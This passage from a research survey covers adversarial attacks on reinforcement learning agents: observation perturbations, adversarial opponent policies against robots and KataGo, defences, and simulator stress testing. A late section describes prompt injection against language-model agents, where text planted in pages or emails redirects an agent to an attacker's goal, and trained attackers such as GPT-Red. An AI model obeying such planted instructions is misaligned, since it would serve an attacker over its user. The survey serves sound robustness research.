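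| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

MAD and RS are the single-step attacks: MAD maximises the change in action, and RS follows a specially trained critic. On HalfCheetah and Ant, RS made the agents stop moving, which earns a small positive return, while the learned adversary made them run backwards. PA-AD did the most damage on three of the four bodies, and its lead was largest on Ant, which has 111 state values compared with 11 for Hopper. Some of the learned adversary's advantage over RS may come from its larger search, since the RS figures are the lowest from only 30 critics.

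The difference is much larger on Atari games. With the same number of training steps, the unsplit adversary barely lowered the agents' scores, while PA-AD often lowered them to the minimum. In Pong, with ε at 0.0002, a DQN agent scored 21 without an attack, 20 against the unsplit adversary, −10 against the fast gradient sign method and −21, the worst possible score, against PA-AD. A tester who had used only the unsplit adversary would have thought this agent robust. In Seaquest, PA-AD did only slightly better than a single-step gradient attack with momentum, which takes little compute. The agent scored 2,304 against PA-AD and 2,337 against the gradient attack. As with the 2017 attacks on Atari agents, rounding to whole brightness levels would erase these perturbations.

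*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) splits the task differently. It first trains a deceptive policy to do as badly as possible in the environment, then perturbs each observation to bring the agent's action probabilities close to the deceptive policy's. This works only to the extent that small perturbations can make the agent imitate the deceptive policy. PA-AD's director, in contrast, learns from what the agent actually does after each perturbation.

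AAT, the temporal attack by He and colleagues, learns from recorded attacks. It estimates each recorded perturbation's advantage, which is how much more damage it does than is usual in that state, and favours perturbations with a high advantage. This lets it learn even from recordings of mediocre attacks. It uses both short and long stretches of history so that successive perturbations work together. He and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier reward-based attacks by about 3%. Against a fixed policy that acts on the full current state, the best attack needs no memory, so using history cannot lower the agent's worst-case reward. The gain must come from more effective training or from tasks in which the current observation leaves out part of the state.

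### How much a computed attack guarantees

If a program solves the Bellman equation exactly, no observation attack within B(s) can push the policy's expected return below the computed value. This guarantee depends on the policy, the perturbation set and the model of the environment, so a retrained agent, a larger ε or a real robot that moves differently from the simulated one requires a new calculation.

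The worst case is at least as bad as the return a trained adversary achieves, apart from sampling error, and may be much worse. Suppose someone claims that the Hopper agent's expected return stays above 700 under every change of at most 0.075. The learned adversary refutes this by lowering the average return to 636, with a standard deviation of only 9 across episodes, whereas RS only lowers it to 794. None of the attacks in the table would refute a claim that the expected return stays above 100.

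The experiments show that the learned adversaries fall short of the optimum. An optimal attack would do at least as much damage as any other attack within the same perturbation set, but on one Walker2d agent that Zhang and colleagues had trained to resist attacks, the older RS attack lowered the return to 3,239, while the best learned adversary lowered it only to 3,663. PA-AD later lowered the same agent's return to 1,224. On the undefended HalfCheetah, PA-AD did less damage than the unsplit adversary, although both methods are designed to find an optimal attack. A tester should therefore run several kinds of attack and report the lowest return. Taking the minimum over 200 noisy averages slightly exaggerates the damage, so the tester should re-evaluate the winning adversary on new episodes.

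### Defences and their retests

Training the agent on attacked observations, the obvious defence, works badly. When Zhang and colleagues trained a Hopper agent with the critic attack active on half the steps, its return without any attack was only 174, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training. They instead proposed a regulariser, a penalty added to the training loss. For each state the agent visits, the penalty measures the largest change in action that any observation in B(s) can cause. They justify this with a theorem that small changes in action can cause only a limited loss of return.

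Finding that largest change is an attack problem. A gradient search with added noise may underestimate it, while a convex relaxation, which replaces the network with simpler bounds, never does. The method is called SA-PPO when used with PPO. On Humanoid, the strongest of five attacks lowered an ordinary agent's return from 5,271 to 884, but lowered the return of an SA-PPO agent trained with the gradient search only from 6,624 to 6,074. The penalty needs careful tuning. On Hopper, the agent trained with the strongest penalty had a return of about 1,436 even without an attack.

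A smooth policy may still work badly when the agent's observations are unreliable, as the grid example showed. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues proposed alternating training with learned adversaries, or ATLA. ATLA updates the agent against a frozen adversary, then the adversary against the frozen agent, and repeats. Their best version also gave the agent a memory and kept the smoothness penalty. Russo and Proutiere likewise found that agents resist attacks better when they have smoother policies or recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next.

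Sun and colleagues retested both defences with PA-AD. They also trained agents of their own, called PA-ATLA, by using PA-AD as the adversary in alternating training. The columns headed "before" give the lowest return under the attacks known until then:

| Body | SA-PPO, before | SA-PPO, PA-AD | ATLA, before | ATLA, PA-AD | PA-ATLA, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,076 | 856 | 1,772 | 1,232 | 1,529 |
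| Walker2d | 2,908 | 1,042 | 3,239 | 1,224 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,028 | 2,512 | 4,806 | 2,576 | 3,840 |
| Ant | 2,511 | −1,296 | 3,765 | 220 | 2,986 |

PA-AD lowered every figure, and on Ant it removed 94% of the return that the ATLA agent had seemed to keep. The earlier evaluation missed this weakness despite using hundreds of adversaries for each agent. The PA-ATLA agents did better, but their figures come from the inventors' own tests and may also fall under a stronger attack. On Hopper, training against PA-AD left the PA-ATLA agent more exposed to the older learned adversary than to PA-AD itself. Its return was lowest against the older adversary, at 1,529, compared with 2,521 against PA-AD.

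Robustness can also cost the agent much of its ordinary performance. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, compared ordinary training with training that maximises the return under the strongest adversary. They applied six attacks, including the learned adversary and PA-AD, with the same limits on ε:

| Body | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, worst attack | Robust, no attack | Robust, worst attack |
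|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 |

The robust Ant agent loses almost none of its return under attack, but its return without an attack is less than a third of the ordinary agent's. An operator who rarely faces attacks might reasonably prefer the ordinary agent.

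Li and colleagues argue that this loss is not inevitable. They consider perturbation sets that contain only observations for which the optimal action stays the same. Then the ordinary optimal policy is also optimal under attack, in every state. The three-state ring does not meet this condition, because its attacker can hide the information that determines the right action. Where the condition holds, the loss must come from training. Gradient methods stop at a policy that no small change improves, and Li and colleagues found that a strong adversary creates many such policies with low returns. Their remedy, BARPO, adjusts the adversary's strength during training. They report that it consistently outperforms training against the strongest adversary.

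A defence can also act after training. In belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning, the agent keeps a list of the true states that are consistent with everything it has seen and done. It finds each action's lowest Q-value across the list, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest. Suppose two states remain possible, and going left is worth 10 in the first and −10 in the second, while going right is worth 6 in the first and 5 in the second. An agent that trusted an observation of the first state would go left, but the pessimistic agent goes right because the lowest value there is 5 rather than −10.

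The original method uses this worst-case reasoning both in training and when the agent acts. In 2026, *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* separated the effects of these two uses by testing each trained Q-function with both the pessimistic rule and the ordinary rule of taking the highest Q-value. On two grid worlds and the pole-balancing task CartPole, the pessimistic rule at test time provided most of the protection. Pessimistic training targets added a smaller gain on one grid and no measurable gain on the other. Agents that trained on attacked observations with ordinary targets and then acted by the ordinary rule did about as well as standard Q-learning.

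Doing the pessimistic calculations in advance therefore does not remove the need for extra computation at every decision. The rule also makes the agent overly cautious when no attacker is present, because the list of possible states rarely shrinks to one. The agent needs to know ε, or an upper bound on it, and in these experiments it also used a model of how the environment changes. That requirement is realistic for a grid world or a pole-balancing task but demanding for a robot with a camera.

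### False observations that look real

All these defences assume that the false observation lies within ε of the true one. For camera images, this limits the false scenes an attacker can show. Changing each pixel by up to 15/255 adds visible noise but doesn't move the pedestrians at a crossing, and a defence that removes noise can recover the scene. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the limit on pixel changes with a requirement that the image look real. Its attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures step by step. The model learns from recordings of the undisturbed environment to generate a plausible next frame from the preceding ones.

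During an attack, the agent's policy and Q-function guide the generator towards frames that make the agent choose an action with a low value in the true state. A second network steers the generator away from unrealistic images. One version of the attack continues from the true history and might erase a pedestrian from the road ahead. The other builds an imagined history, such as one where the car has already passed the crossing. In both cases, the car drives on when it should brake. Sun and colleagues report that SHIFT broke all known defences and lowered returns by more than half in various environments.

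SHIFT still scores each frame by the value of the next action, as the critic attack does, so it is not the worst attack over a whole episode for its own perturbation set. It also does not refute a claim about changes within ε, because its images change by more than ε. Xiaolin Sun and Zizhan Zheng, two of SHIFT's inventors, also worked on the 2026 study of pessimistic Q-learning, which explicitly excludes such attacks. SHIFT's result matters for claims about an agent whose camera feed an attacker could replace.

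Illusory attacks must meet a stricter standard for concealment. Sun and colleagues describe them as requiring the whole sequence of false observations to follow the same probability distribution as a normal sequence. If it does, a detector that sees only the observations can do no better than guess. An ordinary attack might report positions of 5.0, 5.3 and 4.9 metres for a robot that can move only 0.1 metres per step, which a simple check would catch. Illusory attacks do not scale to images, so SHIFT only requires frames to be plausible continuations of the recent past.

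This kind of concealment limits what any defence can achieve with the same sensor. If an attacker can remove a pedestrian from the image without a trace, an empty crossing and an occupied one look identical to the agent. A policy that relies on that camera alone must either treat every crossing as occupied or sometimes hit someone.

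## Training an opponent to make the agent fail

The attacks in the last two sections change what the agent sees, which other people and machines in its environment usually cannot do. A pedestrian, for example, can step into the road but cannot add noise to a car's camera image. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested whether an attacker could make an agent fail just by acting in its environment. They trained opponents to do this and called them adversarial policies. The agent's observations are accurate in these attacks, so a defence that looks for false data will not detect them.

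### How a fixed victim simplifies the game

In a two-player game, the next state depends on what both players do. Let p(s′|s, a, b) be the probability that state s leads to s′ when the attacker takes action a and the victim takes action b. If the victim's policy π never changes, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment, as the learned observation adversary does. Action a then leads to s′ with probability

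Σ π(b|s) p(s′|s, a, b)

where the sum runs over the victim's actions b. This leaves a one-player problem for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The attacker needs to see only the victim's actions, not its weights. Gleave and colleagues consider a fixed victim realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it.

Suppose a victim at rock-paper-scissors plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an attacker who always plays paper gains 0.3 per round on average, because it wins 50% of rounds and loses 20%. Always playing rock averages −0.1 and always playing scissors −0.2, so paper is the best reply. A victim that played perfectly would pick all three equally often, and no attacker could average more than 0 against it. A victim's exploitability is how much more the best attacker gains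 against it than against perfect play, which is 0.3 here. Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for a game as large as Go, but a trained opponent gives a lower bound.

This reasoning applies to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, but drivers mostly cooperate. Even the best possible driving policy may fail to avoid a crash with someone who wants one. A claim about a self-driving car therefore has to include limits on what the other drivers may do.

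### Robots that fall over untouched

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play, in which agents learn by playing against copies or earlier versions of each other. In a contest called You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Gleave's team trained a new blocker with PPO, rewarding wins and penalizing losses only at the end of each episode. Training took 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the original robots, and about eight hours on four processor cores.

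The adversarial blocker won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Being unfamiliar was not enough for an opponent to confuse the runner, since a blocker that moved at random and one that did not move each won less than 1% of episodes. To check that the runner was reacting to what it saw, Gleave and colleagues masked the opponent by replacing its position in the runner's observation with a constant, typical starting position. They left the adversary unchanged.

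| Runner | Ordinary blocker wins | Adversarial blocker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Opponent masked | 78% | 1% at most |

When its opponent is masked from view, the runner does worse against an ordinary blocker but becomes almost unbeatable against the adversarial one. Masking the opponent would not have helped if the adversary had been winning by physically blocking the runner.

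The attack's success varied with the victim and the type of body. In a sumo contest, where a wrestler who falls over loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of episodes, fewer than ordinary opponents did. It did poorly when both wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary having fewer joint positions it could use to confuse the victim, 15 instead of 24, but a four-legged body is also harder to topple, which may also explain the result.

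Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner retrained only on the adversary lost its ability to handle ordinary blockers, but one retrained on both kept most of it. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against each retrained runner. The new adversaries used a different method, lying on the ground and tripping the runner, and won at least as often as the first had.

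### The attack on KataGo

These robots were not especially capable, so their failures might have been due to poor training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

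KataGo's neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. A tree search then explores possible continuations, and the number of visits per move measures how much it explores. The attackers could run the network on any position, as anyone with a copy of the program can, but could not see its weights or compute gradients through it. They call this grey-box access.

Their adversary also combines a network with a tree search, but it differs from KataGo in how it trains and searches:

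1. It plays against a frozen KataGo instead of itself, and learns only from its own moves, because it should exploit KataGo and not imitate it.
2. When its search reaches KataGo's turn, it asks KataGo's network for the reply. An ordinary search would assume that the opponent plays as it does itself.
3. It starts with random weights, so it would lose every game against the full program and learn slowly. It first plays early, weak versions of KataGo without search, and moves to a stronger version or deeper search once it wins often enough.

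The first adversary trained this way took 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while a few of the adversary's stray stones still kept KataGo from scoring its territory. This was a legitimate win under the computer rules KataGo was using, but human players would normally treat those stones as captured. When Wang and colleagues prevented KataGo from passing before the result was settled, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

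They repeated the attack on the patched program. The second adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, which they put at 14% of KataGo's own training compute and later work at 10%. It also beat the unpatched program:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Deeper search helps, but it is not a practical defence because ten million visits take over an hour per move on expensive home hardware. The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

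The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group of the adversary's stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture. A person could save the ring by capturing the smaller group first.

The same adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, although it had never trained against them and its search kept predicting KataGo's replies instead of theirs. In a forum reply, Tony Wang explained why even 3.5% reveals a flaw. A player who won that share of games against the world's top-ranked human would be rated in the world's top 250, yet the adversary loses to Wang, who describes himself as a weak amateur.

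People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the ring attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. The team's project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy.

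### Whether a strange win counts

Nobody normally plays like the trained opponent, so the defeats show nothing about KataGo's average strength. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, played KataGo with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, while the program had only 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin lost the first game badly and won the next two, as 강 reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). A program that the best human plays with such a head start is stronger than people at ordinary Go. The title of the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* draws the opposite conclusion from the attack, but that conclusion is right only if "superhuman" means better than people against every opponent.

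The attack refutes that stronger claim. Someone who relies on KataGo's general competence expects it to handle any legal position at least as well as a decent amateur, and it doesn't. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) makes this expectation precise by calling a system human-robust if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill could take over some of its decisions and consistently get a substantially better result. A human-robust system can still lose to a stronger opponent, as any agent can. KataGo is not human-robust because it loses a ring of stones that an amateur would have saved.

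The objection also assumes that opponents stay the same. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, they were the first to exploit the weakness. A failure rate estimated from earlier games would have been close to zero, and wrong as soon as the attack became public. In August 2026, the champion Ke Jie told viewers of a livestream that people can now beat the top programs by deliberately playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the programs a nine-stone handicap. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) quotes Ke attributing these wins to a bug in the program rather than superior play. The article does not identify the program version, so it is weak evidence about the latest networks.

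### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it against the ring attack by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with the attack under way. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network searching just 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

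Tseng and colleagues attacked later KataGo networks, which had more of this practice, and tested two further defences. For the first, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, because KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks judge whether a group is safe from local patterns and fail on large rings. The table gives results for newly trained adversaries, with their training compute as a share of the victim's:

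| Victim | Visits per move | Attack | Compute | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 6% | 91% |
| | 4,096 | Ring | 13% | 65% |
| | 65,536 | Ring | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Ring | 9% | 75% |
| | 65,536 | Ring | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | Ring, new adversary | 5% | 81% |
| | 4,096 | Ring, last round's adversary | 26% | 59% |
| | 65,536 | Ring, last round's adversary | 26% | 42% |
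| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Ring | 467% | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, a mistake an amateur would not make. It then needs to recapture one stone, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it. A group that had seemed dead survives, and KataGo loses.

The nine-round defence shows that testing against known attacks can be misleading. By the end, the defended program beat every adversary from the earlier rounds. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary from an early version of the original, which had not yet learned the ring attack or played the intermediate defenders. It learned its own variant of the ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, so the defence did make attacks harder. The defence also reduced the program's ordinary strength somewhat, since the undefended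 KataGo beat the defended one in 66% of games.

The transformer had reached roughly the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and won two of three games against professionals. It still lost to the ring attack, so convolution can't be the sole cause of the weakness. Its adversary used more compute than the victim had, so this result doesn't show that the attack takes little compute. But the original adversary, with no further training, also won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. *ResTNet* (2024) combines convolutional and transformer networks and reports that this greatly reduces the ring adversary's success rate from 70.44%, though Tseng and colleagues say the mixed network is still vulnerable.

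Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, because an agent that only plays opponents with the same blind spot never loses because of it. They found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and suggest that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them.

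### Go positions with meaningless stones

An adversarial policy has to play a whole game to lead its opponent into a mistake. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, searched for the mistakes directly. They took positions from real games and added one or two stones that should make no difference, usually deep inside territory one side already controlled. They then checked whether the program chose a losing move.

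The difficulty is in knowing that the move really loses, because the programs play better than any human judge. Lan and colleagues used an examiner, KataGo's network with a search of 800 simulations, while the programs under attack used 50 or fewer. An altered position had to satisfy several conditions:

- The same player moves next, and the examiner's estimate of the winning chance changes by at most 0.1.
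- Each added stone is worth no more than passing, by the same tolerance.
- The program's move in the original position is sound, and the examiner still rates that move as good after the stones are added.
- The program's new move lowers the winning chance by at least 0.5, and would have been just as bad in the original position.

The added stones might also fool the examiner, since it relies on the same kind of network. To help it, Lan and colleagues played the original position's best move in the altered position and had the examiner evaluate the result.

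Running the examiner on every candidate would take too long, so the search first rules out candidates with simple arithmetic. Suppose the attack targets the program's estimate of the winning chance, and the examiner puts that chance at 0.9 in the original position. An altered position is then acceptable only if the examiner puts it at 0.8 or higher. If the program's own estimate for an altered position is 0.6, it can be off by at most 0.4, because the winning chance cannot exceed 1. The attack requires an error of at least 0.5, so the search can skip that candidate without running the examiner. This test removed more than 99% of candidates.

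Finally, three amateur players checked 100 examples. They quickly recognised the added stones as meaningless in 90 cases and agreed about the other ten after discussion. They could confirm every error the program made using its network alone, but only 70% of those it made when it also used search, because these were subtler. For the remaining 30%, the evidence that the move loses is the examiner's evaluation.

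With two added stones, the attack found a losing move in all 19 test games when KataGo used its network alone, and in 68% of them when it ran 50 simulations. With one added stone, the success rate at 50 simulations was 21%. Many errors arose because the network gives too much weight to the most recent move, which in these positions is one of the meaningless stones. Averaging the network's output over two orderings of the last few moves cut the one-stone success rate against the network alone from 84% to 58%.

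Wang and colleagues object that these positions are unrealistic, because the move history implies that KataGo has just played a pointless stone. An attacker who could force that move could also force a resignation. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot steer a game into the positions they found, so their examples refute the claim that KataGo plays sensibly from any legal position, but not the claim that it wins from an empty board. Lan and colleagues in turn dismissed the passing trick as a win that no human referee would accept. That objection does not apply to the ring attack.

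Other searches don't require training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for settings in which multi-agent policies fail, without training or gradients. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests models that continue sequences of game moves. At each turn, the attacker plays the legal move that leads the model to assign the highest probability to an illegal reply. The rules determine whether a reply is legal, so no examiner is needed.

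### Learned attackers against language-model agents

A language-model agent reads web pages, emails and files while it works for a user. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in them to make the agent pursue the attacker's goal instead of the user's. The agent reads exactly what is on the page, so this is also an attack through the shared environment.

*Learning to Inject* (2026) treats the problem as having one player, as Gleave and colleagues did for robots. The state consists of the attacker's goal, the user's task and the text written so far, and each action adds the next piece of text. When the text is complete, the program tries it on the victim agent. The reward depends on whether the agent carried out the planted instruction and whether it still finished the user's task.

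Such attackers have trouble getting started against robust models. Common training methods generate a group of attempts at the same task and reinforce those that did better than the others, so they have nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails. If each attempt has a 0.001 probability of success, only about 0.8% of groups of eight contain any success. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that existing methods stall in this way against frontier models, and uses a curriculum, as the attack on KataGo did. A trained attacker that never succeeds may have learned nothing, so its failure is poor evidence of robustness.

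According to *PIPETTE* (2026), companies now commonly use automated attackers to find successful injections and then train the model to ignore them. The largest published example is OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which trained an attacker and several defending models together, with about as much compute as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning stage of a production model. The attacker earned a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders for resisting the attack and finishing their task. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack, but a varied group of defenders made it look for each model's particular weaknesses.

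The trained attacker, GPT-Red, found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. When it attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a 2025 public competition, it succeeded in far more cases than the human competitors had. After practising on a simulation, it also achieved all three assigned goals against a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4% in the competition scenarios, which OpenAI had left out of that training. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the original human attacks from the competition. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in other sets that OpenAI had held back, including the stronger half of GPT-Red's own, although grading errors account for some of the failures. Wallace and colleagues write that "robustness remains far from solved".

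The Go experiments are a reason for caution about the 4% figure. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attempts, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. The nine-round KataGo likewise beat the adversaries it had trained against, then lost to one trained to beat it. The equivalent test here would be to continue training GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 and measure the success rate again.

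## Searching a simulator for rare failures

Even without an opponent, a car may crash because fog, a badly timed lane change and a poor position estimate coincide, and random tests rarely produce such combinations. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand and fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran 300,000 random episodes, roughly as many as the humanoid's training took, would still have a 6.5% chance of seeing no fall.

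In such tests, the search chooses disturbances, which are the things outside the agent that vary, such as wind, other drivers' actions, sensor errors or the starting position. Let x be the whole sequence of disturbances in an episode, and let p(x) be its probability density under some model of the real environment. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three aims:

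- Falsification looks for any x that makes the system fail.
- Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failing x with the highest p(x).
- Failure probability estimation computes how often an x drawn from p makes the system fail.

Any failing input x refutes the claim that a system never fails. But even the best driver cannot avoid every crash, so a developer also wants to know which failures are likely. A third aim is to estimate the overall probability of failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) pursues all three aims through the third, and points out that a good estimate requires finding the failures and their likelihoods.

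### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the search for the most likely failure as a reinforcement learning problem. The learner controls the disturbances, and its environment consists of the simulator and the system under test. An episode runs as follows:

1. The simulator starts from a fixed situation.
2. At each step, the learner chooses a disturbance xₜ, such as a change in another aircraft's climb rate.
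3. The system reacts, and the learner receives log p(xₜ | sₜ), the logarithm of that disturbance's probability density in the current state sₜ.
4. At the end, the learner receives a fixed reward R_E, which is zero or more, if the system failed. Otherwise it receives −d, where d is the miss distance, such as the closest approach between two aircraft.
5. The learner adjusts its choices and tries again.

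Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failure with the highest total reward is the most likely one. Suppose one failure needs three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each. Its probability is 0.001, and its logarithms add up to −6.9. Another failure needs two ordinary disturbances with a probability of 0.9 each and a rare gust with a probability of 0.0001. Its logarithms add up to −9.4, so the learner receives a higher reward for finding the first failure.

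The miss distance guides the learner before it has found any failure, but its scale affects which episodes score best. If R_E is 0, the better failure above scores −6.9, while a harmless episode with a log-probability of −1 and a miss distance of 5 scores −6, so the learner would favor the harmless episode. The tester has to make the penalty for not failing large enough to prevent this.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS Xa, a relative of ACAS Xu that tells pilots to climb or descend. They had the software only as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so their tree search could not save a situation and return to it. Instead, it chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, because the same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same flight. The search extended the most promising sequences more often than others.

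A failure meant that two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found failures in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, while random sampling with comparable computing time found none. For the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues could not say whether a failure was impossible or the search had missed it. With three aircraft, the search found failures in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these encounters, conflicting coordination messages led the system to give all three aircraft the same climb rate, a flaw the developers already knew about.

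Many of the two-aircraft failures required odd behaviour, such as a pilot first manoeuvring against the system's advice. The simulator also left out the early traffic warnings that real pilots receive, so some of these failures are even rarer in reality than under the model. The method finds the most likely failure according to p, so an inaccurate p can cause it to rank the wrong failure first.

A variant of this search runs two systems on the same seeds and rewards the learner when only one of them fails. In 2,700 encounters, it found 28 flight paths on which ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, did not, and 39 on which only TCAS failed. A developer can use the same comparison to check whether a retrained policy has new faults.

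### Position errors that make a truck crash

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to road vehicles and replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which found more probable failures, more efficiently, than the tree search had. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the method to maritime systems.

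In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) used adaptive stress testing on a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In their scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck, and the search adds errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. In 2,000 random simulations, which took 26 hours, the truck never hit the car, though that result is compatible with a collision rate of about one in 700 runs. After nine hours of training, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs.

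The learner's collisions tended to follow a single pattern and were not especially likely. The reward settings help explain this, because a larger fixed penalty for ending without a collision gives more weight to causing any collision than to finding a likely one. When Warner and colleagues raised that penalty from 1,000 to 10,000, the share of training episodes with a collision rose from 72% to 96%, but the average log-probability fell from −2,124 to −5,360.

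Warner and colleagues also tried DiFS, which generates sequences of errors with a diffusion model, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains the model on those and repeats. DiFS caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but these were more varied and more probable, with an average log-probability of −1,491, compared with −2,870 for adaptive stress testing. Avoiding four of the nine would have required harder braking than the truck can manage. They attribute the other five to the planner.

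The assumed errors follow a normal distribution whose spread grows with distance. Warner and colleagues treat this distribution as the upper limit in a safety specification, and argue that a truck whose sensor meets the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. Their argument is reasonable for the size of the errors but not for their pattern. If errors are independent from step to step, the probability of ten in a row in the same chosen direction is about one in a thousand, but a misaligned sensor produces such runs all the time.

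### A lead car that learns to cause collisions

Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, trained another driver as the adversary, as in the attacks with adversarial policies, and did not tamper with the sensors. They objected that the pedestrian would be to blame in most of the collisions that adaptive stress testing had found for road vehicles. In their own test, a neural network follows a lead car on a motorway and tries to stay two seconds behind it. The lead car is the adversary, and its reward at each step is 1 divided by the gap in seconds, capped at 100, so it learns to shrink the gap. Limits on its speed and acceleration keep its driving plausible, and a follower that runs into it is normally at fault.

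They compared two followers, one that had learned by imitating examples and one that had learned by reinforcement. The table gives the average number of collisions in 2,500 episodes of adversary training:

| Lead car's speed (m/s) | Imitation policy | Reinforcement learning policy |
|---|---|---|
| 17 to 30 | 486.6 | 0 |
| 12 to 30 | 799.6 | 0 |
| 17 to 35 | 315.2 | 1.2 |
| 12 to 35 | 644.0 | 2.0 |

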